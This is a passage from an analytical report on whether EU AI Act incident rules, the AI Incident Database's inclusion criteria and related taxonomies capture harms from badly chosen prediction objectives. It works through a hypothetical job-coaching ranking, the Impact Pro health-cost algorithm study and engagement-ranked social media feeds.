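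Paragraph 32 of the draft limits the duty to report widespread infringements to those that are also serious incidents, so the definition in Article 3(49) still applies. The category of widespread infringement covers any "act or omission" contrary to EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states, and the European Commission advises reading "act or omission" widely. The category requires neither a malfunction nor an individual victim, but a lawful but wasteful ranking would not qualify even without the limit in paragraph 32.

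### The guidance and the delay in late 2026

The draft may still change. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation until 7 November 2025, and in May 2026 the page still offered only the draft. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. There was no sign of one by late November, so it is unclear whether the final version will keep the sentence about deviation and the but-for test. The Commission did publish other final guidelines, on telling people when they are dealing with AI, on 20 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act- Final Guidelines on Transparency Obligations under Article 50*.

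Some countries have produced their own advice. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes a series from Spain's AI supervisory agency that includes a guide to reporting serious incidents.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026), a published response to the consultation, criticises the Commission's draft account of causation for concentrating on failures of a single system on a single occasion. It cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. Such harm can occur without any one of the algorithms failing, which makes it similar to the coaching loss.

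The change that Fernández Ashman and colleagues propose would help less than their example suggests. They want the guidelines to recognise that unexpected behaviour can arise from interactions between systems as well as from one system acting alone. This would loosen the link to a single system and a single event, but unexpected behaviour would still be the trigger. The change would therefore not cover the coaching system, which behaves as expected and interacts with no other AI.

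The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

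Article 73 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives that date for AI in the products listed in Section A of Annex I. But the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the Article 6 rules that classify systems as high-risk. For now, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. The amended text does not resolve this, and the classification rules start last for the products in Digital Policy Alert's entry. Preparations for other high-risk duties follow the later dates. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it will apply from 2 December 2027.

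The Omnibus also changes where some reports go. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose AI model, it will usually report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that one lawfully marketed unit exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

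If the coaching service had started using its ranking in 2026, it could therefore keep using it until August 2030 without having to report even an ordinary malfunction. Correcting the objective could make the reporting duty apply sooner, because ranking people by their expected gain instead of their prospects might well count as a significant change in design. A private company with a similar system has no 2030 deadline, so it could stay outside the Act for as long as it did not change the objective.

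## The AI Incident Database's inclusion rules

The AI Incident Database has no legal force, and nobody is required to report to it. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news story, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. The database opened to the public in November 2020, before the OECD and the EU had settled their definitions. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) counted more than 1,200 incidents in it.

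The AI Incident Database's editors adapt their inclusion criteria as they meet new cases. They explain on the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* page that they do this because no clear lines separate algorithms, intelligence and the harms these may cause. The current rules are in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), whose second version is dated 1 October 2026. Under the guide, a case is an AI incident if someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harming people, property or the environment, or in a "near harm" to them. In a near harm, something outside the system stops a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone, as when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously.

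The database's definition relies on the word "allegedly", which the OECD considered but dropped. The editors record what sources claim without deciding whether the claims are true. An economist would therefore not have to prove that the coaching service lost 150 jobs before the case could enter the database. Someone would have to publish the claim, though, and a claim backed by trial results might be enough.

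### Five questions for an editor

Atherton and McGregor turn the definition into five questions. Their rules are defaults, and an editor may depart from one if applying it strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence.

| Question | What the editor looks for | The coaching service |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | A single occurrence or a traceable series, not a general trend or criticism | Yes, one service allocated 1,000 places under one rule |
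| Is an AI system identifiable? | A source that establishes the use of AI, even if the exact model is unknown | Yes |
| Did the AI system help cause the harm? | A but-for test | It depends on what would replace the system |
| Is there harm or credible near harm? | An affected party and a consequence worse than ordinary inconvenience | Yes, if jobs that people never got count as a loss |
| Is the evidence adequate? | At least one source for the essential facts | Not yet, because nobody has studied the service |

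The first question requires an event, but the requirement is mild. Atherton and McGregor, in their advice on algorithmic decisions, treat a policy concern as an incident once a system makes a consequential decision about an identifiable person or "cohort". They count rankings and allocations as such decisions. The 5,000 jobseekers with poor prospects are a cohort, and the service has a list of their names.

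The case is also easy to date. For an ongoing episode, the editors use the day harm first occurred, which here could be the day of the first allocation. The record would keep that date even if a study found the loss only three years later. The case would also be a single record, because the editors discourage splitting one operation into many entries. If the service used the same ranking on next year's jobseekers, the editors might file that as a "variant", their term for a separate incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. A count of incidents therefore gives little idea of how many jobs people missed out on.

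None of the five questions is about whether anything malfunctioned. Atherton and McGregor want editors to include harm that is "institutionally produced" as well as accidents and malicious acts, and they list harmful rankings among the ways AI can be implicated. They also exclude many malfunctions. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually not an incident, and neither is an outage that affects thousands of users, unless somebody documents serious consequences. On these points the rules suit objective-level failures better than the EU's draft guidance does.

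### Studies that show only a pattern

Atherton and McGregor also list kinds of report that editors should presume to be outside the incident collection. These include:

- forecasts and thought experiments;
- general criticism of a product;
- errors that stay inside testing;
- demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited;
- routine downtime;
- stories in which AI plays no part in the harm;
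- aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events and that do not describe a bounded episode.

The last exclusion matters most for failures of the objective, because the evidence for them is usually aggregate. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to classify an aggregate study as an "issue", a lower tier in the database, if it reports a pattern without identifying specific events. A source that presents only a statistical disparity also remains an issue "until the underlying incidents can be resolved".

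A trial of the coaching service would produce this kind of evidence. It would measure the loss for the group, but it could not identify which people missed out on jobs because of the service. If "underlying incidents" means injuries to particular people, the case could never be reclassified from an issue to an incident.

The decisions behind the loss are much easier to identify than the injuries. The service knows whom it coached, when, and what their predicted chance of finding work was. In their advice on ongoing harm, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check whether a source describes "a bounded deployment and traceable transactions or decisions". The coaching service fits that description. A paper showing that this service lost 150 jobs in a given year could therefore support an incident, while a paper showing that employment services in general waste coaching on people with good prospects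 would be classed as an issue.

Two years earlier, the database's editors had described a more inclusive practice. Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database indexes harms that emerge only across thousands of people, even though these cases are among the hardest to analyse and compare. Their example was an entry alleging that YouTube recommended election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. An editor who applied the 2026 rules strictly could call this a statistical disparity and classify it as an issue.

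The two positions are compatible if the 2026 rule concerns how closely a source ties the harm to a particular deployment, rather than whether anyone can name the victims. The YouTube entry is about one platform's recommendations on one subject. Atherton and McGregor still accept that harm can affect "a social system", and their expanded vocabulary for harmed interests includes "epistemic integrity", which covers people's ability to know and verify things. Both also worked on the 2024 paper, and they don't mention a narrower approach to societal harm in their summary of what is new in the second version.

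This reading seems the most likely, but the text does not confirm it, because Atherton and McGregor never specify whether an "identifiable event" is a decision or an injury. Older entries can't confirm it either. The new rules apply by default to new and revised records, so an entry from 2020 may reflect earlier practice.

### A but-for test that removes the system

Atherton and McGregor word their causal test in several ways. In the shortest version, an editor asks whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. In a longer version, the editor imagines the case without the system's "action, output, omission, or delegated authority".

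Under the European Commission's draft, an investigator removes only the malfunction, so a system that works as specified always has an effect of zero. An editor at the database removes the system itself. Let Y(s) be the number of people in work under the coaching system's ranking, and Y(r) the number in work under whatever would replace it. The effect of the system is then

Y(s) − Y(r),

which can be positive, negative or zero. Y(s) is 5,050, but the rules do not specify r.

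| What the editor imagines without the system | People in work | Apparent effect of the system |
|---|---|---|
| No coaching at all | 5,000 | 50 jobs gained |
| Staff pick people with good prospects themselves | 5,050 | None |
| Staff hold a lottery | 5,125 | 75 jobs lost |
| Staff pick people with poor prospects | 5,200 | 150 jobs lost |

If the coaching disappears along with the system, 50 fewer people find work, and the system appears harmless or even beneficial. An editor could easily reach this answer because Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly, as something that can include human operators and organisational workflows as well as software. This definition helps editors include cases in which software was only one part of a harmful process. But it can hide harm in the but-for test, because an editor who counts the coaches as part of the system also removes the good they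 do.

If the editor removes only the ranking software, the coaches are still there and somebody has to choose 1,000 people. Staff might well choose those with the best prospects, as the budget rule for American training centres once encouraged staff there to do. The same jobs would then be missing without any AI, and the case would fail the test. This is reasonable for a database of AI incidents, since the service would have had the bad objective before it used the software. But the editor would have to know what staff would have done without the software.

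She could look up how the service chose people before it introduced the system, since the old procedure is on record and journalists often mention it. But that procedure is a poor standard for judging an objective, because a system that copied a wasteful procedure exactly would have no effect by this measure, however many jobs were lost because of the procedure.

### Whether "omission" changes the result

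The word "omission" in the longer version of the test might seem to solve the problem. To remove an omission, an editor has to imagine that the missing act happened. If the omission was the system's failure to select people with poor prospects, she imagines that it selected them. The number in work then rises to 5,200, which accounts for the 150 missing jobs.

But any rule for allocating 1,000 places leaves out 9,000 people. If the editor imagined that all of them were coached, 6,250 people would find work, and she would blame the ranking for 1,200 missing jobs, even though most of that loss comes from the shortage of coaches. To get a sensible answer, she must hold the number of places fixed and decide which 1,000 people the system should have chosen. That means choosing a comparison policy, which the word "omission" was supposed to let her avoid.

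Atherton and McGregor seem to mean something narrower by an omission. They mention failed detections, and they describe a failure as something that a system produces, omits or executes "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations". By that standard the coaching system omitted nothing, because its intended task was to predict who would find work, and it predicted this accurately for everyone.

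"Reasonable expectations" gives an editor more discretion. A member of the public may reasonably expect an employment service to put its coaching where it creates the most jobs, whatever its software was specified to do. An editor who shares that expectation can find an omission and a loss of 150 jobs, but one who thinks the service only had to help some people fairly and efficiently enough may find neither. The phrase therefore lets editors compare the result with the most jobs the coaching could have created, which is the better comparison, but doesn't require them to.

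### Entities, direct links and observable harm

Once a case is in the database, outside researchers may label it, and their categories affect which harms appear in an analysis. One set of labels comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and is based on the framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). Under this framework, a case counts as AI harm only if an entity, such as a person, group, company or place, experienced actual or potential harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system.

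A link is direct if people would have escaped the harm without the system, or if the same system had behaved "in a different way". The last phrase makes it easier to include failures of the objective, because an analyst doesn't need to find a fault first. She can keep the coaching service, its staff and its software, and imagine only that the software ranked people differently. Hoffmann and Frase state that a system can harm people even when it functions as expected and its operators use it as intended.

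The phrase is also too broad. Almost any allocation system could have behaved in a way that produced a better result for somebody, so an analyst who read the phrase literally would link nearly all of them to harm. Hoffmann and Frase use a stricter wording in their glossary, under which the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. That wording again raises the question of what would have happened in place of that behaviour.

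The framework separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering or a violation of rights. Hoffmann and Frase separate the two because annotators agree more often about tangible harm, not because they regard intangible harm as less important. Opinion was divided, for example, about an AI camera at a Scottish football match that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might see emotional distress and therefore harm.

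CSET's version of the AI Incident Database framework defines financial loss as the inability to "keep, have, or get" something of monetary value. This would cover wages a jobseeker never earned, which the OECD definition and the EU draft do not clearly cover. But this version classes financial loss as a tangible harm, and tangible harms must affect a specific and potentially identifiable entity. For intangible harms, the people affected need only be "characterizable", meaning they share some feature such as age, race or a medical diagnosis.

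The coaching loss does not fit clearly into either category. Unemployed people with poor prospects are a characterizable group, but their loss is financial, so the lower threshold does not apply. Nor is it one of the intangible harms that CSET tracks, which are harmful content, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. An annotator could still record a tangible harm by treating the whole group of 5,000 as the entity, which is defensible because the group has a definite membership and a trial can measure its loss. An annotator who expects to verify harm in a particular person, as with a broken arm, would probably leave the case out.

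CSET also excludes older kinds of software. Hoffmann and Frase describe a formula for estimating kidney function that included a multiplier for race and for decades underestimated the risk to Black patients. They accept that the formula was directly linked to harm, but do not count it as AI. CSET's labels would also exclude an employment service that lost the same 150 jobs by ranking people with a fixed formula.

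### How rejected reports became "issues"

At first the editors accepted only reports that described an incident. By 2022 a backlog of reports had built up in the review queue, many with useful information about how AI could do harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed keeping these reports in a second tier, as "issues".

McGregor and colleagues modeled the second tier, issues, on computer security, where the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list records software flaws so that people can fix them before an attack. They also thought the tier would be useful if governments began to punish companies for failing to disclose AI incidents. A company could report a problem as an issue first and settle later whether it was an incident.

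In a blog post about the change, McGregor and colleagues gave three examples of reports that had failed the incident test, all concerning harm that might happen later. One described an AI "prosecutor" in China that had not yet harmed anyone. Another warned about deepfakes in online relationships but cited no specific case. The third showed that small alterations to street signs could fool image-recognition software, although nobody had exploited this on a road.

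In a harder example from the paper, harm may already have been occurring. The database had received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints. The editors held these reports back until there was a known case of the software misidentifying someone. They could instead have treated the system's existence as a violation of Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But McGregor and colleagues pointed out that removing the software might not end the harm, because the checkpoints and their human operators would remain. The case could then fail the but-for test, and calling it an issue at least kept it in the database.

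A single misidentification would have been enough for the system to count as an incident, because misidentifying someone is an execution failure with a date and a victim. The objection to the system's purpose would apply even if the software recognised every face correctly. Under the practice that McGregor and colleagues described, a more accurate system was therefore less likely to count as an incident, even though greater accuracy could make surveillance more effective.

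The 2026 rules might lead to a different decision, because Atherton and McGregor list interference with civil liberties as a harm and do not require an error. The but-for problem would be the same as in 2022.

### Issues as a home for harm already under way

A failure of the objective that does not qualify as an incident seems to fit the issue tier. The current rules define an issue as alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The coaching service as it stands could qualify under "or be detected", because the loss is real and nobody has noticed it. Someone who suspected that the ranking wasted coaching could submit a published analysis arguing this, and an editor could accept it without a trial.

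In practice, the editors have mostly thought of issues as future harm. Paeth and colleagues say issues are often "incidents waiting to happen", and Atherton and McGregor describe an issue as a hazard, a vulnerability, a recurring concern or a potential harm. Paeth and colleagues also planned to align the definition of issues with the OECD's definition of hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. That change would remove the part of the definition that covers the coaching service, unless the editors kept the words "or be detected".

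The rules also become inconsistent once an economist runs a trial and detects the harm. Harm that has occurred and been detected is by definition not an issue. But if an editor treats the trial as an aggregate study without event-level cases, the rule on such studies makes it an issue. The issues would then include measured harm as well as risks that have not yet caused any.

An issue also gets less attention than an incident. It is a report without an incident record, so it lacks the standard date and the fields for the developer, the deployer and the people harmed. Researchers who count or classify the database's incidents will not include it. This makes sense for a proof-of-concept attack, because nobody has been hurt. But a ranking rule that deprives 150 people of a job every year would be treated the same way, only because the evidence for the loss is a group average.

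The tier is still somewhat useful for such cases because it keeps reports that the editors would once have turned away. Anyone can search for these reports, and an editor can later use them as sources for an incident. But the tier cannot correct the statistics on AI harm, because its cases are not counted as incidents.

### How many entries blame the objective

No published count separates objective-level failures from other incidents. Two sets of labels in the database come close to providing one, and both suggest small numbers, largely because of how people and software assign the labels.

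The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy records what a system was for, how its makers built it and which technical causes led to the harm. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page listed the five most common causes that annotators regarded as almost certain:

| Known technical failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Generalization failure (the system copes badly with new cases) | 68 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 |
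| Lack of transparency | 42 |
| Distributional bias | 39 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 |

None of the five causes is a badly chosen objective. If annotators use a label for that, it can apply to at most 36 incidents, because a more common label would be in the table. The five most common "potential" causes, which annotators regard as probable, don't include a badly chosen objective either.

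Pittaras and McGregor explain in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that expert annotators infer causes from news reports and technical knowledge, without investigating the systems themselves. In their first batch of 41 incidents, about half of the labels were only "potential". A bad objective could in principle have a label, because annotators may create new ones and Pittaras and McGregor expect some failures to lie in a system's specifications. But they also suggest that annotators look up the causes assigned to earlier incidents with similar goals and methods, so if the first annotators overlooked the objective, later ones may well do the same.

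Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the GMF taxonomy focuses on technical failures, while the database also contains incidents in which nothing technical failed. They suggest that annotators need not apply the taxonomy to those incidents, so the cases most like the coaching service may have no GMF label.

The other set of labels uses categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covered 988 incidents in July 2026. Of these, 261 were in the domain of AI safety, failures and limitations, including 253 in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness". That leaves at most eight incidents, or 0.8% of the total, for the domain's four other subdomains combined, including "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", the category closest to a misspecified objective.

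The number of objective-level failures could be higher than eight. The coaching system has no goals of its own in any ordinary sense, so a classifier might easily put it elsewhere, such as under unfair discrimination or increased inequality, or even under "lack of capability" if an article describes it as ineffective. Conversely, some of the eight may have nothing to do with a bad objective, because the four subdomains also cover matters such as dangerous capabilities and the welfare of AI systems.

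A language model assigns these labels. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* post describes a tool that asks Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to summarise each incident, identify the reported harms and choose the categories. A second request rates the severity of the harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository, whose incident tracker publishes such classifications, reports that the tool agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but advises users to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to check them. A more accurate classifier would not help much, because it can work only with the harms that a report describes.

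According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* page, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and the share of fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025. These cases usually involve someone who set out to do harm, and often a specific victim. As their number grows, failures of the objective will make up a smaller share of the database even if they remain just as common.

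Hoffmann's category of "integration harm" fits the coaching service better than any of these labels. It covers harm that is an unintended consequence of deploying a system in a particular context, and she separates it from errors, malfunctions and bias. She suspects that the database underrepresents such harm because journalists prefer more spectacular cases. Atherton and McGregor likewise warn researchers that the database may miss harm "unfolding as ordinary administration", and that a lack of records does not show a lack of incidents.

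## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The coaching service is invented, but American hospitals have used a system with a similar flaw. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that gives patients risk scores, which hospitals use to decide who gets extra care. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the program as Impact Pro, a product of Optum, part of the insurance company UnitedHealth Group.

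### Why the algorithm predicted cost

Hospitals use such scores to fill "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer places to the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding these patients would require estimating how much each one would gain. Hospitals instead assume that the people with the greatest needs gain the most, so developers only have to predict needs. Impact Pro did this by predicting each patient's total medical costs.

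The system therefore used need as a proxy for benefit and cost as a proxy for need. The study tests only the second proxy.

Cost was a reasonable thing to predict in some respects. Insurance claims record it for everyone, sicker people generally cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Predicting cost was also the industry's usual practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

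But a patient's costs also depend on how much care she can get. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, working hours and child care make it harder for poorer patients to get care, and that discrimination and mistrust of doctors also reduce the care Black patients receive. A patient who could not get to a clinic had lower costs, so the algorithm gave her a lower score.

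### The gap in illness at equal scores

The researchers used a large academic hospital's records on primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

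Each year's score came from the previous year's insurance claims. The researchers compared it with the patient's health and costs in the year after those claims. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

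To estimate how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not have selected patients this way, because the procedure relies on their later health, which nobody knew when the system calculated the scores. The simulation shows how large the gap was, but a practical rule would probably have changed enrolment by less.

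### Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

Impact Pro predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, subsequent costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Among the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found little sign of bias. The developers had also left race out of the inputs.

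In its defence, UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune. The statement is correct, and it describes a failure of the objective. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed the problem, because Black patients did cost less than equally sick White patients.

### How a second label revealed the loss

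Outsiders can rarely study a commercial algorithm this closely, because companies keep their data and methods secret. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label (the quantity developers trained it to predict), along with the hospital's health records. This let them train new algorithms on the same patients and change only the label.

The researchers trained one algorithm to predict total cost, one to predict avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and one to predict the number of active chronic conditions. All three excluded race. They then tested the algorithms on the third of the data held out from training and looked at the patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile.

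| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubles the Black share of the group. (The 14.1% is lower than Impact Pro's 17.7% because it comes from the researchers' own cost model.)

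Each row can be compared with the others as a policy for filling the same number of places. The researchers could make this comparison without a trial because the hospital recorded chronic conditions for everyone, whether or not they were in the programme. This would not be possible with the coaching service's records, because they do not show what coaching adds.

The second label also doesn't show how much a place would have helped a patient, only who would have received one. From these data, the hospital could in principle list the patients who would have received a place under the health label but did not under the cost label, but it could not tell which of them would have avoided a medical emergency. Obermeyer and colleagues define label bias as the gap between an algorithm's prediction and "some unobserved optimal prediction", so the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, though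 it is closer to need than cost is.

Even a hospital that mainly wants to save money has a reason to look at the second row, because its programme can only save spending that better care would prevent. Patients selected using the avoidable-cost label account for 21.5% of that spending, compared with 18.7% for patients selected using the total-cost label.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within what chance could produce. Enrolling the same number of people with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

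### The three definitions before and after publication

Under the OECD's wording, the use of the algorithm could count as an incident years before anyone published a study. It was a continuing circumstance that affected a group and led indirectly to a worse allocation of care than a health label would have produced. The kind of harm is less certain. The study did not measure injuries from missing a place, so a violation of rights through unequal access to care is easier to show than harm to health. Before publication, a sceptical analyst could have called the cost label a hazard.

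The EU AI Act did not exist in 2019 and would not cover an American hospital, but suppose a public hospital in Europe used the same system once the high-risk rules applied. Before the study, the system's provider would not have known about the harm, so it would have had no reporting deadline. Afterwards, it could still argue under the European Commission's draft guidance that nothing had malfunctioned. Limb (c) would be more likely to apply, because equality law compares the treatment of Black and White patients. The provider might therefore have to report racial discrimination within 15 days of learning about it, but not the additional untreated illness.

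The AI Incident Database depends on published sources, so its editors had nothing to record before the study. The editors might have accepted a well-argued suspicion about cost labels as an issue if someone had published one. The study's evidence is aggregate, but it concerns one hospital's programme and a score for each patient, so it can support an incident under the 2026 rules.

The database contains the case as incident 124. The record, AI Incident Database's *Optum Algorithmic Health Risk Scores Reportedly Underestimated Black Patients' Needs*, is dated 24 October 2019, the day the study appeared. The patients' data are from 2013 to 2015, so the database's current rule on dates would make the record's date at least four years earlier. Anyone who counts incidents by year will therefore place this one in the year it was discovered. The editors have not always dated slow harms by their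 discovery. Their record of a kidney test that allegedly underestimated the risk to Black patients is dated March 1999, long before the database existed.

The record lists the harmed party as "Black patients", so the editors did not require an identifiable individual. It lists Optum as the developer and an unnamed large academic hospital as the deployer. The software that applies the MIT categories put the case under unfair discrimination rather than AI safety, failures and limitations. A researcher who searched the second category for badly chosen objectives would miss one of the best-documented examples.

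### Whether the case depended on race

All seven reports attached to the database record have headlines about race, racism or Black patients. Mozilla's *UnitedHealth used a discriminatory algorithm for ranking care urgency*, an entry in another public database, also treats the case as discrimination.

Race was also the basis for regulators' legal objection. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that their letter relied on state rules barring insurers from using or promoting discriminatory algorithms. The regulators did not have to prove a malfunction or a bad motive. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that they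 called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

The study's figures also show a loss unrelated to race. With the same number of places, patients selected using the cost label had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, while those selected using the health label had 14.8%. A hospital trying to reach the most illness would therefore have reached about 41% more by switching to the health label. Obermeyer and colleagues published these figures but described the algorithms' performance as "notably similar" and presented the racial make-up of the groups as the important difference.

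Suppose cost had understated need just as often among White patients as among Black patients. The hospital could still have lost the same 4.3 percentage points, but the Black share would have been about the same under either label. New York's regulators would have had no case under a ban on discrimination, and limb (c) of the EU definition would not have applied. The OECD and AI Incident Database definitions do not require a protected group, so the loss could still have qualified under them. However, someone would have had to look for the loss and publish it, and journalists would have had to find a difference between two training labels newsworthy. The loss would probably have gone unrecorded, although a single case cannot prove this.

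One proposed standard for health-care algorithms would include such a loss. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* describes an unbiased algorithm as one that gives the same score only to patients with the same basic needs. This standard applies within a racial group as well as between groups. No real predictor could meet it exactly, so a regulator would have to decide how much difference in need to tolerate between patients with the same score.

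### What has changed since 2019

After the researchers contacted Impact Pro's maker, the company repeated their analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include the improvement in a later version. There seems to be no public account of whether hospitals received it or how the New York inquiry ended.

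*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the finding came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The company's national replication largely answers this concern for Impact Pro, but it does not show how many other products have the same flaw.

Researchers now have better tools for finding poorly chosen prediction targets. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But similar problems have appeared elsewhere. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes a scheduling system that gave Black patients 33% longer waits because it relied on information such as employment, postcode and missed appointments.

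Medical societies have also begun to remove race from clinical formulas. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* explains that in 2023 an expert panel of the American Thoracic Society recommended this change for diagnosing lung disease. Removing race would not have fixed Impact Pro, which never used it.

A federal rule addresses health-care algorithms more directly by banning discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the main American law on health insurance (Federal Register, 2024). The rule also requires hospitals and other covered organisations to look for tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics (CustomsMobile, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). This duty would cover Impact Pro only because it used age and sex. If a developer removed those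 two inputs, hospitals would no longer have to look for the tool, even if its cost label continued to disadvantage Black patients, though the general ban would still apply. A court has since struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among the provisions struck down.

In July 2026, HHS, the federal health department, stopped treating unintended racial disparities as violations of Title VI, the civil rights law for organisations that receive federal money. It will now consider statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. Impact Pro's developers had excluded race and chosen a standard industry label, so intent would be very hard to show. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But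 Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear how far the 2024 rule still covers unintended disparities.

Under New York State guidance from July 2024, an insurer that finds a disproportionate effect on a demographic group must look for a less biased alternative, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The guidance covers decisions about whom to insure and what to charge, so it would not require a hospital to try a second label when it chooses patients for extra care.

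## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Most large social media platforms use an algorithm to decide which posts each person sees and in what order. Like the hospital algorithm, it predicts something a company can easily record, which here is engagement (clicks, likes, replies, reposts and viewing time). Critics argue that ranking by engagement makes people angrier and more hostile to their political opponents. If it does, the harm to any one person is small and builds up continuously, so researchers look for it by randomly assigning people to different feeds and comparing the results.

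### How a feed ranks posts

On Twitter, now called X, around 42 million daily users write some 400 million posts a day but read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a 2025 review. The platform removes clearly illegal material, picks candidate posts for each user, and ranks them into a timeline with advertisements in between. Because the company earns money from advertising, it wants to keep people entertained and on the platform. But that goal is too general to determine which of two posts should rank higher, so the company needs a proxy.

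A typical algorithm estimates the probability *p* that a user will engage with a post in each of several ways, and adds up the probabilities using weights *w*:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

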